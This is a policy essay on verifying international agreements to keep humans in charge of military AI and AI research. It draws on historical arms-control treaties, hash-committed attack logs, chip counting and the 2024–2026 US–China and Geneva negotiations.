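After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were planning expensive new battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap ships and limit the total tonnage of their largest warships. For every five tons that Britain and the United States each kept, Japan could have three, and France and Italy could each have 1.75.

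Japan's admirals feared that this would leave them too weak to win a war in the Pacific. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted the ratio after the other two agreed not to build up their island bases there, which made it harder for an American fleet to reach Japan in fighting condition. In effect, the deal reduced what Japan stood to lose by having the smaller navy. Negotiators of an AI agreement could look for similar trades.

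The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed any, because battleships take years to build and are difficult to hide. The navies scrapped their ships as promised. But the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* points out that the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and a new race to build cruisers began. A conference in 1927 failed to stop it. One in London in 1930 limited these ships too, but Japan later demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones. The treaty's limits had lasted 14 years when the Japanese delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936.

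Competition had moved to whatever the treaty left out, and the same would probably happen with an agreement on human review. If governments promise that only a person can launch nuclear weapons, they may compete to build faster AI warning systems, and the person may just approve whatever the system reports. If they ban drones that choose their own human targets, they may put more effort into software that chooses the targets and leaves a soldier to press the button.

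Even with this displacement, an agreement on AI would still help if the new competition did less shared harm than the old. Similarly, a race to build cruisers was cheaper than one to build battleships. But negotiators would have to work out beforehand where their rivals' efforts, and their own, were likely to go.

### Germ weapons without inspectors

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Britain then proposed an international ban with on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed the inspections from the text that became the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

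A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a large expansion of its own programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including standby factories that could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. In 1989 the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain and described the work. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying it to Western leaders, and Russia admitted it only in 1992.

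Fear of the United States seems to explain little of this. Until 1971, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing in secret. But Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the reports had not affected the decision. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a domestic motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering to the Soviet Union. Proof that the Americans were complying would not have removed that motive.

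The deception did little harm to the United States. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Leitenberg found no evidence that Soviet biological weapons could have reached the American mainland outside Alaska. A state can tolerate an agreement without verification if it would lose little when a rival cheats. A state with submarines at sea would lose little if a rival broke an agreement to keep nuclear launch under human control, but it would lose a lot if a rival broke a ban on automated AI research.

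### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. They make routine visits and oversee the destruction of stockpiles. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection", which can begin within 12 hours of notification and which the accused state has no right to refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

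Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The weak point was enforcement. Investigators exposed the attacks, but the other members imposed only a mild penalty, suspending some of Syria's rights under the treaty.

Scharre and Lamberth explain that Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, used gas because he was attacking his own people and did not fear retaliation. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Inspections therefore support restraint between rivals that can hurt each other, but do much less for people who can't retaliate, such as civilians exposed to AI target selection.

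### Landmines and a growing threat

An antipersonnel landmine is about the simplest weapon with no human in the loop, since it explodes when someone steps on it. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans mines designed to go off because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. It doesn't cover mines that a soldier sets off by hand, so in effect it bans one kind of delegation.

The treaty banning antipersonnel mines has worked well in many places. By 2022 it had 164 members, and Scharre and Lamberth report that states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine and Finland raised the possibility of leaving. Russian forces laid antipersonnel mines in Ukraine after the full-scale invasion of 2022.

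In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw from the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations. Members had promised never to use these mines "under any circumstances", but the treaty lets them leave on six months' notice. If a country is at war when the notice runs out, it must wait until the war ends, so a government that feared an invasion had good reason to leave before one began.

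The five countries left because Russia, which had never accepted the ban, was becoming more threatening, and they thought they had more to lose by going without mines. They were not responding to cheating by another member, so better inspections would not have kept them in. An agreement on human review would risk losing members for the same reason if it left out a hostile neighbour that could delegate decisions to AI freely.

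### The arms control "dead zone"

The papers in the Perry World House and RAND collection broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of valuable mental work.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about what makes the AI race dangerous. Kreps thinks the main risk is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do and miscalculate. She argues that a faster, more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners. If Kreps is right, an agreement that slows AI development could do harm by prolonging the uncertainty. Her argument doesn't apply to keeping people in charge of weapons, because that doesn't require anyone to slow down research.

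Vaynman and Volpe make the fullest case against traditional arms control for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look nearly identical and the technology is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But to check an AI model, they would probably need its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it, which no government or company wants to hand over.

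Vaynman and Volpe would therefore keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI instead of trying to limit AI itself. Armies could run it on separate hardware and networks, or give it a "watermark", a built-in signature that outsiders can check. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set and enforce the standards. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to valuable markets.

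One proposed precedent for separating military AI from civilian AI is rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart. But both governments already wanted the silos to protect their missiles. A general who can hide his AI among civilian systems has no similar reason to separate it.

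The dead zone is also a bigger problem for some forms of competition in the table than for others. It rules out almost any agreement on cyber agents, because the banned software and the permitted software are the same. It matters much less for nuclear launch, which has no civilian version. An agreement on AI research could avoid the problem by covering all large projects, both civilian and military, but governments would have to accept the commercial cost.

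Even if the cartel worked perfectly, it would not settle the question of human review. A watermark could prove that a drone was running military software, but not that a person had approved its strikes.

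## Could an inspector tell that a human is still deciding?

A promise to keep people in charge of weapons could mean three different things, and an inspector would need different evidence for each:

1. The system cannot act until it receives an approval.
2. A person gave the approval, every time.
3. That person had enough time, information and authority to refuse.

An inspector could check whether a drone has a physical lock on its trigger, whether officers send the signals that release it, and whether those officers are deciding. Each check takes more evidence than the one before. An engineer can check for the lock by tracing the wiring between the drone's computer and its trigger, and doesn't need to repeat the check unless somebody alters the drone. But the lock only means that something has to send a signal before the drone can fire, and a computer program can send one as easily as an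 officer can. To show that officers sent the signals, an army would need a record of every attack. Even a perfect record of button presses would not show whether an officer was deciding or just signing off, as in nominal review.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, write that turning some permitted weapons into fully autonomous ones could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They consider it virtually impossible to prove that no such switch exists, and expect states to find the attempt far too intrusive. They therefore propose checking what people did rather than what the machine could do.

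### How much detection is enough?

Inspectors do not have to catch every violation to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a state gains b if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability p. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)b − pL on average, compared with zero for complying. A state does at least as well by complying whenever:

p ≥ b / (b + L)

In the two-player game described earlier, a player who cheated gained 2 points in the first year and lost 3 in each year after the deal collapsed. If we count only one year of that loss, the agreement needs a 40% chance of detection to deter cheating. The other rows in this table use invented numbers.

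| Situation | b | L | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with submarines at sea automates its nuclear launch | 0.1 | 3 | 3% |
| The original game | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| The same game with a penalty ten times as heavy | 2 | 30 | 6% |
| A secret AI project that could win a lasting lead | 20 | 3 | 87% |

Heavy penalties could partly make up for weak inspection, but other states are often unwilling to impose them, as Syria found after it used chemical weapons. False alarms also limit how much penalties help, because a government that expects punishment for things it did not do has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability f, that state loses fL on average, and the required detection rate rises to (b + fL)/(b + L). With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the 40% in the table becomes 46% and the 6% becomes 16%.

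The formula is about whether a state would choose to cheat, but its rival also needs to discover the cheating before the damage is permanent. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that works on a forbidden weapon in secret. In each period the state may succeed, and if it doesn't, its rival may notice. Suppose the chance of success is 20% a year and the chance of exposure after a failed year is 40%. The state then has a 38% chance of finishing the weapon before its rival notices. If the weapon is harder to build, with a 5% chance of success each year, the figure falls to 12%.

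Mediocre inspections may therefore be good enough for weapons that take a long time to build. They are much less useful against a software switch that an army could flip on the first day of a war.

### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann wrote their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. The proposal relies on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. One common method turns any file, from a single word to a two-hour video, into a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one pixel of the video gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to make a second file with the same code.

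An army can therefore hand over the code now, keep the file secret, and reveal it years later. If the file still gives the same code, nobody has altered it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. In 1990, the physicist Richard Garwin suggested using commitments to check declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme has five steps:

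1. The officer's console saves what the officer saw and did, including the video feed, the commands, and a camera view of the officer's hands and screen. It also saves codes from physical keys that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon does not work without the keys.
2. When the officer orders an attack, a device on the console calculates a hash of the last stretch of this record and stores it with the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, it has hardware and software that anyone can examine.
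3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired. The order has to come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes. The army keeps the records themselves.
5. If there is good reason to suspect that a machine attacked by itself, the organisation asks the army for the record of that attack and checks it against the hash.

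Suppose a drone hits a convoy at 14:02 and the survivors claim that nobody was controlling it. The army would have to produce a record, made before 14:02, of an officer choosing that target. It could not film a fake one afterwards, because the hash of the new film would not match the original hash.

The army reveals only the records that someone challenges. A thief who stole the organisation's database could still see when an army attacks and how often, because each hash comes with a time, so Gubrud and Altmann are not quite right that the thief would get nothing but "strings of gibberish". *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, offers a partial solution, in which armies could send their commitments in daily or weekly bundles, combined so that nobody can count the weapons behind them. The study also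 finds that the logging scheme needs no speculative technology, unlike most ways of checking weapons.

### Gaps in the record

A hash can show that nobody changed a record, but it can't show that every attack has a record. An army could leave some drones off the register and not fit them with glass boxes. If the victims of an attack demanded the record, the army could deny that the drone was its own. This might be hard to disprove in a war where both sides fly thousands of cheap drones.

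Wreckage might show whether a human made the decision, but many drones now explode on impact, which would destroy the box on board. Jamming could also stop the console's hash from reaching the weapon. The 2013 design is better suited to drones that fire a missile and fly home than to many of the drones used in Ukraine.

A drone that passes inspection on Monday may be running different software on Tuesday. Harack and colleagues discuss hardware that would prove which AI model a drone had loaded, but nobody is known to have built it, and they guess that it would take several years. Locking the software permanently would be simpler, but armies need to update it often. Even a drone that cannot fire by itself could take orders from an automated system elsewhere. That restriction would still limit what the drone could do, because it would depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

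Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They propose to address this with the camera pointed at the officer's hands. Such footage is weaker evidence than it was in 2013 because AI can now generate convincing video. The army would need to have a fake video ready when it gave the order, since the hash fixes the record at that moment. This is more work than forging a record after a complaint, but a government could automate it.

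The record can help an inspector detect nominal review. It shows what the officer saw, when the picture appeared and when the order followed, so an inspector could discover that the officer took two seconds. Such a record from the strike on the school in Minab might have shown whether a person approved the target and how old the image on the screen was. But it cannot show that an officer who waited 30 seconds was thinking about the target. If a treaty set a minimum time, an army could comply by having the software disable the button until the time was up.

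Gubrud and Altmann would require a commander to be able to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and to hold fire otherwise. An officer could not then approve one of Maven's recommendations based on Maven's own analysis. This high standard makes sense, given how readily people defer to automated advice. But an army that had to go through the raw data for every target would lose most of the software's benefit, and it's hard to imagine the Pentagon agreeing to that.

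Testing reviewers with planted errors would give better evidence of real review, but an army could hardly share the results with a rival, because the rival would learn which decoys work.

*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a shorter article by Gubrud and Altmann, argues that records, inspections and ordinary intelligence together would deter cheating, because the military benefits are "uncertain and hypothetical". The benefits look less hypothetical now that drones in Ukraine finish attacks after jamming has cut the link to their operators. The 2013 paper also predicts that powerful autonomous weapons will need large tests that would be hard to hide. That is hard to reconcile with its own point about the switch, because if a permitted weapon is one setting away from a forbidden one, an army can do most of the testing legally.

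### Why armies turn inspectors away

Inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also expose the inspected state to attack. Coe and Vaynman show that this trade-off sometimes leaves no level of inspection that both sides would accept.

In the two-player game, each state is 3 points better off if both keep their reviewers. Suppose an inspection thorough enough to reach the 40% threshold also gives the rival information worth 4 points in a war. A state would refuse it even if it intended to comply. It might accept a lighter inspection that gave away only 1 point. But if the lighter inspection caught only 20% of cheating, the rival would have no reason to trust the agreement, and the states would fail to reach a deal they both want.

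Opening human review to inspection is awkward for an army because the details could help an enemy. An enemy who learned that the army has 25 officers on duty, each taking half an hour per case, would know that it can approve about 50 attacks an hour, and could plan an assault that requires more than 50 approvals an hour.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the Gulf War. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed how weak its forces were, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered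 only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

These cases fit the theory well, but a government that never wanted limits can also cite secrecy as a reason to refuse inspectors. Such refusals are therefore weaker evidence for the trade-off than they seem.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tested the reasoning behind their "dead zone" on 24 military technologies. They sorted them by how easily outsiders can recognise the military version and how widely armies and businesses use them, then looked at what happened when states tried to limit them.

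| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: agreements that relied on spying or limited inspections |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: almost no agreements |

The bottom right corner is the dead zone, where negotiations fail. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check, and they would not open their other space systems to inspectors.

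For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. Checks on conduct, such as Gubrud and Altmann's records, reveal a violation only after the damage is done. States might accept that for a single drone strike, where the evidence could still support a penalty, but they would not accept it for a nuclear missile launched by a machine.

Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about weapons for much the same reasons. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They judge that rules about what data centres compute can't be verified today but could be after the same five years of effort.

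### Counting chips

Large-scale AI development is easier to inspect than a drone because it needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre.

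Finding the chips that already exist is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there were 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It found the buildings for only 15%, although it searched just for the largest sites. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

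Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are easy to mistake for ordinary buildings. Half a million untraced chips could be split across 50 sites just below that limit. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to train one large model across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, splitting up the chips might not slow a cheat much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

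Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are computing. One approach, compute accounting, is to audit how the available chip-hours were used. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator declares jobs that used 70 million, only 2 million are unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 10 million.

The operator could lie about the declared jobs, so inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments of the declared work and check that the results match. If 5% of the segments are false, rerunning 50 of them has a 92% chance of exposing at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance is 39%, just short of the threshold in the original game. The same arithmetic would apply to attack records if a treaty let inspectors open some at random without waiting for an accusation.

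*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log their own work | A government might tamper with them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to build and test suitable versions |
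| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips did | Needs a separate computer centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

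A complete version of any one layer could expose a violation, but the layers can also be effective together when each is weak. If each of the six caught a violation only 20% of the time, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 74%. Assuming full independence is optimistic, since a government that can corrupt the network taps can probably corrupt the sensors as well, though it would also have to silence its own staff.

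The network taps could use the same cryptographic idea as the glass box. A device records hashes of the data that enters and leaves the chips. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. A program there checks whether the data match the hashes and whether the work followed the rules, and releases only the verdict. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches such a device for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. If this worked, it would ease the trade-off that defeats weapons inspections, because no foreign inspector would need to see the developer's code.

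Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices to new features inside the chips. Rivals could jointly build a simple network device using older manufacturing methods and check it thoroughly. Nobody can examine an entire modern AI chip without destroying it, so neither side could be sure what else a new feature did.

### What exists now, and how long the rest would take

Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little new technology. But the great majority of the methods they review need years of research first. Baker and colleagues also expect governments to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress.

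In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software can already tell AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to be in enough of the world's chips.

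| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | None, once governments allow it | Scher and Thiergart |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Detailed checks at a few key data centres | About one year, as a crash programme | Harack and colleagues |
| Stronger checks covering many more chips | One to three years of intense effort | Harack and colleagues |
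| Meters built into new chips | Five and a half to eight years | Ansari |

The estimates differ mainly because it's quicker to attach a device to an existing data centre than to wait for a new generation of chips. They are also guesses about equipment that mostly does not exist, and the shorter ones assume that governments make it a priority. Even one to three years is longer than the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American models lead Chinese ones. If a government didn't start paying for the equipment until it wanted an agreement, it could lose the lead it hoped to bargain with before the equipment was ready.

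Governments could use export controls to practise inspections before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists checks that the United States could use on chips it sells abroad. An auditor could direct a live video tour of a data centre, or ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips. A buyer who had smuggled those chips elsewhere would struggle to comply.

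Ansari argues that the equipment does not have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors work to the same standard. A broken seal gives them a reason to ask questions, even though it does not prove that anyone stole uranium.

### Who is directing the research?

Counting chips cannot show whether people direct the research that runs on them. A laboratory where 500 scientists plan every experiment could have the same chips, use the same power and train the same model as one where AI agents plan everything. The RAND paper's methods are for rules stated in terms of models, data and code, such as a limit on the size of a training run, not for a rule about how an organisation works, such as requiring a person to choose the experiments.

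Network records would come a little closer to showing whether a human is deciding, because they could include the messages between staff and AI agents. An inspector might see that somebody's account approved a plan at 10:15. As with the officer at the console, the inspector would still have to establish whether a person was there and had read the plan, but would have no camera footage to help.

Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers are well suited to revealing whether most employees follow security practices that plainly affect their daily work. Checking what AI agents produce is also part of people's daily work, so if a company quietly stopped, hundreds of employees would know. But this source of evidence shrinks as automation advances, because a laboratory whose agents do nearly all the research needs few employees and can choose the most loyal ones.

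Negotiators could instead limit something that inspectors can measure, such as the share of computing power used to make AI more capable. Such a limit would slow the research but would not prove that a person was in charge of it.

Inspectors could still catch some false claims with simple arithmetic. Suppose a laboratory says that its 500 researchers check every result, but according to its records, its agents finish 100,000 tasks a day. Even if the researchers did nothing else for eight hours, they would have only 2.4 minutes per task. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the claim is false. A low number of tasks wouldn't prove the claim true, though. With 5,000 tasks a day, the researchers would have 48 minutes for each, but they might still approve them all without looking.

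## What have governments agreed so far, and what stopped them going further?

No government has accepted a binding international rule that a person must approve what a military AI system does. So far governments have made only political promises, which they can abandon without breaking any law and which include no inspections. The United States and China have both joined all four promises in this table, although the only account of the Shenzhen promise is the American one.

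| Commitment | What it promises | Who made it | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China | They can't |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A way to communicate about AI incidents | United States and China | Unclear |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | A person takes part in any "major" military action | United States and China | They can't |
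| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Experts will draft "an instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2028 | 128 members of a UN weapons convention | Nothing to check yet |

### Human control of nuclear launch

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In their Reuters report, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt called this the first step of its kind between the two countries, but said it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

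In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had already promised more, telling a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. That covers the information a leader receives as well as the final order. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so a government could comply while letting AI judge whether an attack was under way and giving its president ten minutes to agree. Stanislav Petrov faced that earlier judgment in 1983, when he had to decide whether to believe a warning that turned out to be false.

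The United States also included this broader promise in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it from the version that other countries endorsed that November. The declaration is voluntary, and neither China nor Russia has joined it.

Russia has made no comparable promise about AI. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but does not rule out machines producing the warnings and advice he relies on. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI. Russia and the United States both voted against it, although the United States had been promising much the same thing since 2022.

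In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the Lima statement was not a bargain, because each government had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. They say the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce the statement.

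If so, this is the case in the two-player game where each side does better by showing restraint, whatever its rival does. Neither side would lose anything by keeping the promise, which would also explain why neither insisted on inspections. The promise may still calm fears. A Chinese planner who believed the Americans had automated their launches would have a reason to speed up China's own response. That reason may be getting stronger, since Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that the Pentagon expected China to hold much of its growing arsenal at higher readiness by 2030.

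### Did the 2026 summits renew the promise?

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and neither government's published accounts seem to repeat the Lima sentence. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump said they had discussed "denuclearization" and that he had received a very positive response, though he did not want to say that anybody had committed to it. The Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026).

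The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November came closer to a renewal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

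The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention weapons. Trump told NBC that the two men favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

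If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions. A nuclear launch is surely a major military action, so the understanding may include the earlier promise. But almost any war would satisfy his summary, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Because a president ordered the American campaign against Iran, it would have met this standard even if software had chosen and approved all 13,000 targets. Two warships that exchanged fire for 15 seconds under software control might not break the understanding either, since no single shot is a major operation.

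Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. He may well be right, because the understanding doesn't require either side to give up anything it is known to want.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. Even if each member independently had a 98% chance of accepting a text, there would be only about an 8% chance that all of them would accept it.

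At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how negotiators scaled back the proposal in closed-door talks.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
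| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and add further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
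| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol binds the states that join it, but an "instrument" could be just a list of recommendations. "Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" because experts can work on a text even if no government has agreed to aim for a treaty.

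Russia had blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and it rejected the word "negotiate" to the end. Its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. Løvold, who favours a treaty, also blames the United States. He writes that both countries had spent the week weakening the text, as they had done with an expert report in September. But the specific objections he reports from the last night all came from Russia.

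Their stated reasons differed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and pointed to its earlier paper, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The final text asks a group of government experts to draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". He has a point, since the members had talked for over ten years without agreeing to draft anything. But the members must still decide by consensus in 2028, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol.

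The convention's protocols bind only the states that join them, so the two countries could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. They probably expected a protocol to put pressure on them even if they didn't join it.

### What China would ban

China's position is harder to pin down, and neither Løvold nor Jurist names it among the countries that objected. In papers it submitted to the convention in 2018 and 2022, China described a kind of autonomous weapon that it considers unacceptable. The weapon must have all of these features:

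- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes at any point in its operation.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns and changes by itself in ways that people do not expect.

This ban would not cover a drone that hunts for soldiers by itself if its operator could switch it off. Nearly every weapon that the Pentagon's directive calls fully autonomous would also be exempt. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. China can therefore support this ban without giving up anything useful, while opposing the wider rules that most countries want.

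China has also said that AI governance belongs mainly at the UN. A foreign ministry spokesman repeated this in September, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). This position leaves open which rules China would accept there.

### Summits, votes and a treaty elsewhere

Governments have also discussed military AI at a series of summits outside the UN, where no country has a veto because joining the final declaration is optional. The big powers have become less willing to join these declarations too. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither signed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did.

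The Spanish declaration contains 20 non-binding principles. It affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages states to share information about how they oversee these weapons, where national security allows. In Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", because governments want responsible limits but don't want to handicap themselves against their adversaries. If he is right, a non-binding declaration can't solve the problem.

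Support in the UN General Assembly is much wider, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. At the committee stage, 164 states voted for such a resolution in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but no in 2025. Russia voted no each time.

The Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote. It did this in 2013 with a treaty on the arms trade, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Willing states can also negotiate by themselves, as they did over landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Jurist cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or are open to one. That would be more than enough states to start negotiations.

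But such a treaty might not include the countries that matter most. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. None of the seven countries that led the push in Geneva (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) is racing another to automate its army. If Russia stayed out, any of its neighbours that joined would also be bound by rules that Russia was not, which is why several of them left the landmine treaty.

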